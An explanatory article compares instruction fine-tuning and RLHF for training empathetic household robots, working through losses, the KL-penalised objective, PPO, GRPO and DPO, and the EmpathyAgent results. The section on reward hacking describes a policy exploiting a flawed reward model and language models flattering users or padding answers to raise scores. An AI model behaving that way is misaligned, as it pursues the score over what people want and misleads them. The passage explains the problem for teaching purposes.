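# Instruction Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Which Makes an Embodied Agent Behave Better Towards People?

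## What does it mean to train an embodied agent to be empathetic?

An embodied agent is a system that acts through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated figure in a simulated home. Developers have two main ways to teach such an agent to respond to people's feelings. They can give it examples of good responses to copy (instruction fine-tuning), or they can reward it for the responses that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Both methods are standard for training chatbots. The problem is harder for a robot, because responding kindly often requires it to find its way around a home.

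Suppose a household robot is dusting the living room when a tired woman comes home from work, sits down on the sofa and sighs. She has not asked for anything. The robot could bring her water, play music, ask about her day, or keep dusting and leave her alone. *EmpathyAgent* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduces its test of empathetic action with a nearly identical scene, in which a person sits on a sofa and sighs, and the agent infers from background information that the person is sad and fetches water. Water is a reasonable guess, but it could sometimes be wrong.

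Researchers call the trained model that makes this choice a policy. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. When the woman sighs, for example, a policy might assign a probability of 50% to offering water, 30% to asking about her day, 15% to staying silent and 5% to playing music. Both training methods make some responses more likely and others less likely, but they differ in where the information about good responses comes from.

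### From the sigh to the glass

Chen and colleagues divide the agent's job into three steps. The agent first has to understand the scene (the woman is tired, and perhaps something went wrong at work). Then it needs a plan in ordinary language, such as "get her a drink". Last, it has to turn the plan into commands its body can carry out: walk to the kitchen, take a glass, fill it, walk back, put it on the table. The simulated home accepts only certain commands, so an empathetic plan can still fail if one of its steps is impossible. Chen and colleagues therefore score whether a sequence is executable separately from whether it is empathetic.

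An older account from research on social robots, *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction* (Park and Whang, 2022), describes four stages: a cue from the person, an internal process in the robot, an outcome of that process, and a response. It deliberately separates the outcome from the response, so a robot can register that someone is unhappy and still show nothing. A robot that goes on dusting after the woman on the sofa sighs may have gone through every stage and decided to leave her alone, or it may have missed the sigh. She would see the same behaviour in both cases, and a training method that scores only behaviour would give both the same score, unless the scenes vary enough for the oblivious robot to make a mistake.

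The right response also depends on what the agent remembers about the person. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), a benchmark that simulates weeks in a household with a robot, gives the example of a resident who is tying their shoes by the door and remarks that it is raining. If the resident has said before that they cycle to work and want their rain jacket, the robot should fetch it. If they drive and have said they need no rain gear, there may be nothing to fetch. A sigh is vaguer than a remark about rain, so interpreting it depends even more on what the agent remembers.

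### Understanding, expressing and helping

"Empathy" covers several things, and an agent can have some without the others. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) asked 21 American chatbot users what they meant by the word and sorted the answers into five components. Three are internal: understanding another person's experience, resonating with it (having matching emotions) and caring. The other two, expressing empathy and helping, are observable. Most of the interviewees thought chatbots didn't resonate or care. They still valued the understanding, the expression and the help, and some counted it as help when a chatbot challenged their opinions. The researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the sample leaves out sceptics.

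In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) define computational empathy as simulating empathic responses by recognising and responding to emotional states. They note that existing approaches address how a system expresses emotion rather than genuine feeling. Neither instruction fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on whether a robot could feel anything.

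That leaves understanding, expressing and helping, and an agent can do any one of them without the others. A robot might correctly recognize that the woman is tired but do nothing useful about it. It might say "you look worn out" and stay where it is. Or it might bring her water because it brings water to everyone who sits down, which helps her this time but involves no understanding of her. Expressions of empathy can also seem out of place. Lim and Yalçin describe a game-playing agent called MAX that cheered when its human opponent won, which users found strange in a competitive game.

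There is some evidence that people want robots to reason and understand more than they want them to feel. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 people in Sweden, most of them under 26, to rate from 0 to 100 how much of each mental ability a robot should have. For five of the six kinds of robot, abilities such as reasoning and understanding a person's goals averaged between 69 and 76. Abilities to feel, such as feeling happy or feeling pain, mostly averaged between 25 and 29, but averaged about 42 for the companion robot. A few respondents volunteered that they wanted a robot to understand pain without feeling it.

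### Appropriate and competent

Social appropriateness is how well an agent's behaviour fits the feelings, expectations and norms of the people present. Task competence, a separate property, is how reliably and efficiently the agent does what it set out to do, including whether it produces actions it can execute.

Either can occur without the other. Suppose the woman is on the phone to her mother. One robot waits for the call to end before setting off for the kitchen, then drops the glass. Another delivers the water without spilling it but talks over the call to announce it. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) drew the same distinction in 201 videos of people dealing with robots. They separated technical failures, such as losing an object while grasping it, from violations of social norms, such as asking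 for directions again after a person had already given them correctly. People talked more after a norm violation and less during a technical failure. Yet *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, found that almost all the errors in published studies were technical and that only a few studies looked at norm violations.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between reaching a goal and following social norms along the way. It uses 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach an ordinary goal either politely or rudely, for instance by using a crosswalk or by cutting across the road. It scores the goal and the norm separately on the same sequence of actions, and counts a violation even if the agent ends up in the right place. With no hint about norms, three AI models reached the goal 67.4% of the time and followed the norm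 24.7% of the time. Reminding them of the general kind of norm improved compliance, and stating the exact rule improved it further. A good part of the failure therefore came from not noticing that a norm applied, and far less from being unable to follow it.

LUDIUS shows the reverse case, in which a robot has a suitable intention but fails to carry it out. Kim and colleagues scored whether the robot attempted something socially appropriate and, separately, whether the episode succeeded. In the household of an older couple called Margaret and Arthur, GPT-4o, by now an old model, attempted something appropriate in 61.3% of episodes but passed only 27.3%. Frequently, the model wrote a reply as text but never issued the command to speak, so the resident heard nothing. Newer models have largely closed this gap between attempting and passing. GPT-6 Astra attempted something appropriate in 93.3%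 of the same couple's episodes and passed 92.0%, and it passed 83.5% across all six parts of the benchmark. However, LUDIUS leaves out motor control, so its robots cannot fail through physical errors such as dropping a glass.

The two properties are not always easy to separate. In one LUDIUS episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for some. Even a gentle, well-worded refusal fails if the robot leaves the cup within her reach. The appropriate response here is to perform a physical task and move the cup.

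### Copying good responses

In instruction fine-tuning, developers collect situations paired with good responses and train a language model to reproduce the responses. An example for the living room might describe the woman and her sigh, then list the commands that end with a glass of water on the table. The model learns to predict that list piece by piece, and each adjustment makes the recorded response a little more probable in similar situations. The method is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it trains on responses that somebody has already chosen. Roboticists call it behavioural cloning when the examples are recorded movements. Because the examples contain only good responses, the model gets no direct information about which alternatives are nearly as good, such as bringing tea instead of water, and which are awful, such as playing loud music.

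Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a mixture that included generated social scenarios, robot demonstrations and a stronger model's recorded runs. These examples seem to have taught the model more about operating the robot than about what a considerate robot would do. Its overall success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9%, but most of the gain was in execution. Averaged over all the episodes, the share of commands that worked rose from roughly 62% to 84%, while the share of appropriate attempts rose from roughly 57% to 66%. On the safety episodes, the share of appropriate attempts fell from 60% to 55%. The overall improvement may be somewhat overstated because some of the training episodes came from the same generator as the benchmark, though none of the test episodes were used in training.

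### Rewarding preferred responses

RLHF starts with a judge comparing two responses to the same situation and picking the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the judge would prefer and to score any response. The policy then produces its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this is stressful before suggesting one quick run-through and a rest. Both replies contain usable advice, but a judge can choose the warmer one without anybody having to define warmth. Training on comparisons also pushes the policy away from the worse response, which copying does not do. However, the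 policy is now trained to maximise the reward model's score, which is at best a stand-in for what people want.

RLHF began with agents that act. In Lambert's account, one of the first systems close to modern RLHF was TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions as it acted. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of agents playing Atari video games. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. Instruction fine-tuning developed separately, from projects that recast many language tasks as written instructions with written answers. In 2022, OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, first training the model to imitate about 10,000 examples and then applying RLHF.

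Lambert writes that modern RLHF-trained models always go through instruction fine-tuning first, because a judge learns little from comparing two responses that are both gibberish, or two plans that the robot cannot execute. For most developers, the question is therefore what RLHF adds to an instruction-tuned model and whether it makes the model worse in any way, so treating the two methods as rivals is a bit misleading.

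In the usual RLHF setup for text, an episode ends after the model gives one answer and gets one score. This works well enough for a robot policy that writes out its whole plan in advance, but not for a robot that sees the woman wave the glass away and has to think again, because its first action has changed the situation for the next one.

### Where the reward comes from

The feedback in work described as RLHF often does not come from humans. A reward can come from people, from a language model that stands in for them (AI feedback), or from a hand-written formula (a rule-based reward), and authors do not always distinguish these clearly. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model with what they call RLHF, but GPT-4o picked the more empathetic response in each pair, guided by some examples that people had labelled.

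A rule for the living room might give one point whenever a full glass ends up within the woman's reach. The rule takes almost no effort to apply and is always applied the same way, but it gives the same point to a robot that wakes her up to deliver the water. Rules are much better suited to judging competence than social behavior. LUDIUS, which uses its checks to grade models, follows this division by using rules where it can to check the positions of objects and the log of commands, and an AI judge to assess the meaning of what the robot said.

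How far to trust such a judge depends on the question. The LUDIUS judge checks a list of specific items, such as whether a reply gives away a surprise that one resident is preparing for another. On items like that, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 90% of the time, roughly as well as the annotators agreed with one another. On open questions of preference, models may not reflect the variety of people's answers. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 210 household scenes to 100 people and to seven language models, each playing 16 different personalities. One conflict they considered was a user who is upset but concentrating on work, where offering comfort and staying quietly nearby both seem reasonable. With the number of answers equalised, people chose 4.68 different actions per scene on average, and the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46. An agent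 trained on those models' choices would learn from a narrower range of preferences than it will meet among the people it lives with.

Human feedback is expensive and inconsistent. Lambert puts budgets for preference data on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, which helps explain the appeal of AI feedback. In Xu and colleagues' data, people disagreed so much that the most popular action in a scene won only 51.5% of the votes on average. Each participant also answered one question twice, and 56 of the 99 with usable answers changed their first choice the second time, though a single repeat cannot distinguish carelessness from a real change of mind. Developers commonly average people's ratings, but *StARS* (2026), a paper on personalising robot behaviour, warns that models trained this way smooth over real differences between people. If slightly more than half of all tired people want water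 and the rest want quiet, a reward model fitted to the pooled votes will favour bringing water to everybody.

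## What does each method optimise?

Instruction fine-tuning maximises the probability of recorded responses. RLHF maximises a score minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Most of the practical differences between the methods follow from these objectives.

Suppose the dusting robot has only three ways to respond to the woman's sigh. Before training, it keeps dusting with probability 0.70, asks about her day with probability 0.25 and brings her water with probability 0.05.

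### The loss for copying examples

A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised training minimises a quantity called the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the situation, y is the example response, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response in that situation. If the example is "bring water", the loss starts at −log 0.05, or about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). It falls to 0.69 when the probability reaches one half, and to zero when the robot always brings water.

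Real examples usually show different responses to the same situation. Suppose somebody asks the woman about her day in 60 out of 100 examples and brings her water in the other 40. The average loss is then lowest for a robot that asks 60% of the time, brings water 40% of the time and never dusts. A robot that always brought water would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the response in the other 60 examples. The formula doesn't include rewards, so the robot learns the same 60/40 split whether people love or hate being brought water.

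The loss also treats every departure from the example as an error, regardless of how much it matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of training models to copy human-written summaries, which does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Similarly, nothing in the loss makes it worse for a robot to forget to fill a glass than to take a mug instead.

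### From choices to scores

RLHF needs a number for each response, but judges supply choices between pairs. Most developers convert one into the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes that a judge's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If dusting scores 0, asking scores 1 and bringing water scores 2, a judge should choose bringing water over asking 73% of the time and over dusting 88% of the time. Adding ten to all three scores would not change these percentages.

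The reward model learns these scores from the recorded choices. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss for each comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and it is 2.13 if the reward model scores the rejected response two points higher.

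Pooling votes into one score hides how strongly people feel. If judges choose water over being left alone 55% of the time, the model scores water 0.2 points higher, whether every judge is nearly indifferent or 55% strongly want water and the rest strongly want to be left alone.

### Reward minus a penalty

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The starting model, p₀, is normally the one that instruction fine-tuning produced. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new policy's responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and large if the robot now often does things that it almost never did before. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

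Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single response, and it stops the policy from producing outputs that the reward model can't score reliably because they are very different from those it saw in training.

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, write the objective as the average, over the policy's own responses, of r − β log(p/p₀). Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(p/p₀) − r/β. This equals the average of log(p/q) − log Z, where q is the distribution p₀ × exp(r/β) ÷ Z. The average of log(p/q) is the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Since log Z doesn't depend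 on the policy, the best policy is q.

The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

With the scores of 0, 1 and 2, the robot's three responses come out as follows.

| Response | Start | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Copying 60/40 examples |
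|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dusting | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Ask about her day | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bring water | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | | 0.81 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Bringing water has the highest reward, but with β at 1 the best policy does it only about a fifth of the time. Always bringing water would earn a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 3.0, for a total of −1.0. Changing nothing would score 0.35, and the best policy scores 0.56. Halving β halves the penalty for any given change, and water becomes the most common response.

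Copying does slightly better than either version of RLHF in this table because somebody had already left dusting out of the examples. If 60 of the examples had shown dusting and 40 had shown asking, the copying robot's average reward would be 0.40, and its supervised loss would be unchanged.

A small β can also turn a slight majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Suppose a robot starts out equally likely to bring water or stay quiet, and judges prefer water 55% of the time. With β at 1, the optimal policy brings water 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 88% of the time. The reward model is the same in both cases, and only the penalty for departing from the robot's starting behaviour has changed.

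### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Developers can't calculate the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. When the response is a plan made of many commands, there are too many possibilities to list. Instead, developers use training algorithms that move the policy towards the optimum in small steps.

Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, called a value function or critic, estimates the policy's average score. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. At the start, the robot's average reward is 0.35, so bringing water (reward 2) has an advantage of 1.65 and becomes more probable, while dusting (reward 0) has an advantage of −0.35 and becomes less probable. PPO also limits how far one batch of responses pushes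 the policy. With a limit of 20%, a batch stops raising the probability of bringing water once it has gone from 0.05 to 0.06, and the policy then has to produce new responses.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy generates several responses to the same situation, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the robot tries four times and dusts twice, asks once and brings water once. The average reward is 0.75, so water is 1.25 above average, asking is 0.25 above and dusting is 0.75 below. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO's critic requires extra computation and memory. Avoiding this is the main attraction of methods without a critic.

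GRPO suits chatbots better than robots. Lambert observes that it is more natural for a language model to give many answers to one prompt than for a robot to take many actions from one state of its environment. A simulator can return to the moment when the woman sighed, but in a real living room the robot cannot repeat that moment to try another action. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the robot takes a detour through the bedroom while delivering a much-appreciated glass of water, training reinforces the detour along with the delivery. PPO's critic makes a separate estimate for each token, so it can in principle distinguish the detour from the delivery.

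Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution above and turned it around. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards also follow from the best policy: each one equals β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every response to that situation. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant and leaves a loss that involves only the policy and the starting model:

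loss = −log σ(β log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)])

This holds for the numbers in the table, where β is 1. The probability of water rises from 0.05 to 0.211, a log ratio of 1.44, and that of asking rises from 0.25 to 0.389, a log ratio of 0.44. The log ratios differ by 1, as do the two rewards. DPO can therefore train on the comparisons directly. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

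In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of a text. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several later comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert writes that, in practice, training often lowers the probability of both and lowers the rejected one more. A robot trained only on comparisons between water and asking could reach the right gap by cutting water from 0.05 to 0.04 and asking from 0.25 to about 0.07. It would then dust 89% of the time, even though none of the comparisons mentioned dusting.

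PPO and GRPO sample fresh responses from the policy throughout training. The original form of DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs that the starting model or another model generated beforehand, although newer online versions generate and judge new pairs during training. Rejection sampling is a hybrid in which the model generates several responses, the reward model selects the best ones, and the model then trains on those with the ordinary supervised loss.

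### Good responses that nobody wrote down

PPO and GRPO score the responses the policy generates, so they can reinforce a good response that appears in none of the examples, such as switching off the robot's noisy brush and dimming the lights. Supervised training on the 60/40 examples would push the probability of that response towards zero, along with everything else that isn't in the examples. If the robot tries it and the reward model gives it a high score, reinforcement learning makes that response more common.

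Stiennon and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can produce a model whose summaries people prefer to the human-written ones it learned from. Paid labellers compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy with PPO. People also judged the final summaries. A perfect imitator of the human-written summaries would win about half of its comparisons against them. A supervised model won 43%, while a model one-tenth its size trained on human feedback won 61%. Some of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time.

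A Reddit summary is much easier to judge than a robot's behaviour over several minutes. The labellers could read a post and two summaries in full, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People disagree far more about social situations in the home, so a home robot's reward model would be trained on noisier data.

In preference training, the model also learns from the worse response in each pair, though this might not be the method's most important advantage. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal on why models forget less of their earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. They tested whether this happens because the model learns from its own responses or because it learns from bad responses as well as good ones. Learning from its own responses accounted for the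 whole difference, and learning from bad responses had no discernible effect.

Supervised training minimises a KL divergence measured over the examples, so the loss is high wherever the examples contain a response that the policy rarely gives. RLHF minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction, measured over the policy's own responses. It can therefore learn only from responses that the policy already gives sometimes, so each change tends to be small. For the same reason, RLHF can settle on one good response and neglect others that are just as good, whereas supervised training would cover them all.

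Learning from its own behaviour can also help an agent that acts in steps to handle its mistakes. A robot that copies demonstrations has seen only the situations its demonstrators got into. Once it has let the glass slip, it may be in a situation no example covers. Stiennon and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of supervised training. A robot that practises will drop some glasses during training and receive a score for what it does next.

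### Responses that the policy never tries

The exact solution describes where training would end up if it could try every response. If there were an excellent fourth response to the sigh, with a reward of 10 but a probability of only 0.0001, the formula with β at 1 would assign it 56% of the new probability. Reinforcement learning would probably never get there, because the response turns up about once in 10,000 samples and can't be rewarded until it does. The chance of seeing it at least once in a GRPO group of 32 attempts is about 0.3%.

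Such small probabilities are common when the response is a long plan. A robot with an even chance of getting each of twelve commands right will complete the whole sequence about once in 4,000 attempts.

Researchers call this the exploration problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) measured it on mathematics, with a rule-based reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a large training set, and it produced a correct answer to fewer than half. On the rest, every attempt scored 0, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from them. Adding a bonus for more varied output made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Mixing in easier problems helped little, because the model mostly got better at the easy ones.

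Showing the model the opening lines of a human solution and letting it continue by itself did help. Some of these attempts succeeded, and the skill transferred to the same problems without the hint. A household robot could practise in a similar way by starting some episodes in the kitchen with the glass already in its hand.

In supervised training, somebody else has already found the excellent response, so the model doesn't have to. The less likely the model is to produce a response, the larger the loss on an example of it. The loss on one example of the excellent response is −log 0.0001, or 9.2, compared with 3.0 for bringing water.

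This is another reason to do supervised training before reinforcement learning. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a model had to solve mazes by generating videos, and a rule checked whether the path was right. The untrained model almost never got one exactly right, and reinforcement learning alone gave poor results. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning substantially outperformed supervised training alone. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book about training with rule-based rewards, recommends the same order and suggests giving partial credit if the reward is still zero. The robot, for example, might get some reward for reaching the kitchen.

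Supervised training can bring a rare response within reach, but it may interfere with later reinforcement learning if the examples are too far from what the model would normally produce. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trained search agents on examples from a much larger model and found that this could make later reinforcement learning unstable, even though the examples were well formed. Examples that the agent could plausibly have produced itself worked better. Qu and colleagues similarly found that training on expert solutions often limits what reinforcement learning can add afterwards.

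DPO is an intermediate case. It doesn't generate new responses during training, but its pairs can come from any source, so a developer can include the excellent response in the data and have judges compare it with the usual ones.

### When the score or the examples are wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If nobody wrote a response down, often nobody judged it either, so the reward model has to estimate its score. When the estimate is high and correct, the robot has discovered a good response, but training will also reinforce a response whose estimate is far too high.

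Suppose the judges liked glasses of water so much that the reward model gives a score of 6 to lining up five glasses in front of the woman. The robot does this 1% of the time at first, and dusts 69% of the time instead of 70%. With β at 1, the optimal policy lines up the glasses 70% of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so more than 99% of the time. Raising β to 2 reduces this to 14%, but then the robot brings a single glass, which is what the judges wanted, only 9% of the time. The KL penalty limits both behaviours because it depends on how far the policy moves from where it started, whether the change is good or bad.

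Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model of what people want. He connects it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In language models, the results include flattering the user, long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on the training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking model can do very well in new situations, as long as it is tested with the same faulty score.

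In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues split preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second to check the results. The policy's scores on both models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This check could still miss an error that both halves of the data shared, such as a general preference among the judges for long answers.

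The problem remains when a rule replaces the learned score. Verma, whose rewards all came from programs, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Imitation is also risky, because the model copies the flaws in its examples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe some misconception, developers might want a model to know about it but would not want the model to repeat it in half of its answers. Stiennon and colleagues similarly note that the supervised loss rewards a model for reproducing careless summaries as much as careful ones. If a fifth of the people demonstrating for the robot talk over the woman's phone calls, the robot will learn to do so about a fifth of the time.

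After fine-tuning, the robot repeats a bad habit from the examples about as often as the demonstrators showed it, and a developer can find the habit by reading the examples. An error in the reward model, however, may concern something the robot hardly ever does, such as lining up five glasses, so it may go unseen until training has made that behaviour the robot's most common response.

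## What happened when both methods were tried on the same agent?

Only one published study seems to have trained the same empathetic agent with both methods. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta, with instruction fine-tuning and another with what they call RLHF. They measured how closely each copy's actions matched a set of reference answers. The fine-tuned copy scored 55.87 out of 100 and the RLHF copy 23.75.

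This seemingly clear win for fine-tuning is weak evidence that it produces a kinder agent. The fine-tuned copy had trained on answers of the same kind as the reference answers. The RLHF run was so short, and its adjustments so small, that it seems unlikely to have changed the model at all.

### Ten thousand scenes in a simulated home

The scenes take place in VirtualHome, a simulator where a figure can walk around a furnished home, pick things up and switch appliances on and off. Chen and colleagues started with 100 invented characters, each with two personality traits, a profession, hobbies, relationships and some life experiences. One is an aggressively ambitious lawyer who grew up in poverty, is distant from his family and collects rare coins. The researchers also scripted 20 short sequences of movement, such as walking to a chair and sitting down, and turned each into a video, averaging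 about 16 seconds.

They paired each of the 100 characters with each of the 20 sequences. For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo wrote five situations, along with something for the character to say, which made 10,000 scenes. In one scene, the lawyer comes home after a long day in court, sits down and admires a new addition to his collection. Each video appears in 500 scenes, so a robot that saw only the video of somebody sitting down could not tell the lawyer from anyone else. Nearly all the information about what the person needs is in the text.

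A language model then wrote two possible responses to each scene, each a list of commands followed by something for the robot to say. To make the two differ, Chen and colleagues prompted the model with a different conversation each time, taken from a collection of empathetic human dialogues.

The robot has 50 commands, plus the option of doing nothing. Twenty-eight tell it to fetch an object and put it on one of two tables. The rest tell it to switch something on or off, sit down, or combine several steps, such as cooking chicken and serving it. This leaves out a lot of what a considerate person might do. The robot can switch the radio on but not off, and it has no command for a hug, although Chen and colleagues begin their paper with a stranger offering one to somebody who is ill and alone at a hospital.

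Each command stands for a fixed routine. Fetching a glass of water always means walking to the glass, grabbing it, walking to the table and putting it down. The agent doesn't have to plan these movements, so task competence here mostly means choosing commands from the list and formatting them correctly. The agent also writes its whole plan at once and gets no information about how the person reacts.

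### Five human judgements

Chen and colleagues had human annotators choose the more empathetic response in five pairs and explain their choices. They put these examples into a prompt and had GPT-4o label the remaining pairs. The reward model therefore learned from thousands of GPT-4o's judgements, which people influenced only through the five examples. By the usual definitions, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Chen and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with GPT-4o's choices between responses.

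The five examples were as follows.

| Person | Preferred actions | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer admiring a new coin | Water, folder, radio | Water, radio |
| Nurse who has just tidied up after her children | Water, TV | Toilet paper |
| Artist looking for inspiration | Radio, coffee | Book |
| Shy librarian nervous about returning a call | Water, book | Apple |
| Travel blogger planning his next trip | Coffee, book | Book |

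The annotators explain their preferences by referring to the people. They say the folder gives the lawyer somewhere to store his coins, and the librarian needs a distraction because it would be wrong to push her into a decision. But in all five pairs, the preferred response also has one more action than the rejected one and includes a drink. Four of the five rejected responses have no drink.

GPT-4o could have learned from these examples either that a kind robot pays attention to a person's circumstances or that it does more things and brings a drink, because both rules get all five pairs right. Similarly, part of the apparent improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries came from people preferring longer summaries.

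The dataset is public, so anybody could check whether GPT-4o had this bias by counting the commands in the preferred and rejected responses. If GPT-4o did, a reward model trained on its labels would rarely favour leaving somebody alone. Chen and colleagues clearly don't think doing more is always better, since one of the example answers in their prompt for a separate planning test is to do nothing and compliment the artist. But none of the five labelling examples shows a robot holding back like this.

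### The two training runs

Chen and colleagues used 9,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing. For instruction fine-tuning, they used the preferred response to each training scene and ignored the rejected one. The model received the character's background and spoken line, along with a written list of the character's movements, and learned to reproduce the preferred response. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

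For RLHF, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, starting from Llama 2 7B, which is older and slightly smaller than the model they wanted to improve, Llama 3 8B. They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, again using LoRA. The policy generated responses in rounds of 1,024.

| Setting | Instruction fine-tuning | PPO stage of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training responses | Preferred response in each pair | Policy's own responses |
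| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
| Batch size | 2 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
| Approximate number of updates | 4,500 | 70 |
| Initial KL penalty (β) | None | 0.01 |

The learning rate sets how much each update changes the model. Each number of updates is 9,000 scenes divided by the batch size, assuming for fine-tuning that the model updated after every batch.

### Results

The main tests used 100 scenes drawn at random from the 1,000 test scenes. Chen and colleagues compared each model's actions with the preferred response to the same scene, using three measures of similarity. Overlap counts the actions the two responses share. TF-IDF is similar but weights some actions more than others. LCS (longest common subsequence) also accounts for the order of the actions.

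| Model | Overlap | TF-IDF | LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B with RLHF | 23.75 | 18.41 | 20.35 |
| Llama 3 8B with instruction fine-tuning | 55.87 | 47.34 | 49.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.00 | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| GPT-4o | 24.39 | 18.32 | 20.95 |
| GPT-4-vision | 34.93 | 28.29 | 30.67 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.00 | 31.56 | 34.75 |

Before training, Llama 3 8B usually took no action and produced only a short line of dialogue. The version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions did even worse, with an Overlap of 0.40. It often copied the placeholder names for actions from its instructions instead of filling in real commands. These are failures of competence and are little evidence of whether the models could tell what a tired person might want.

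The 32-point gap between the two training methods is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of scenes. Each scene's Overlap is between 0 and 100, so the standard error of an average over 100 scenes is at most about 5 points. However, Chen and colleagues report only one run of each method, with one group of settings.

Chen and colleagues suggest that RLHF did worse because they hadn't trained the reward model enough, and say they will work on a better one. They posted their paper in March 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026, and no follow-up or replication seems to have appeared.

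### What a high Overlap means

The formula for Overlap is:

Overlap = 2 × (number of actions in both responses) ÷ (actions in the agent's response + actions in the reference)

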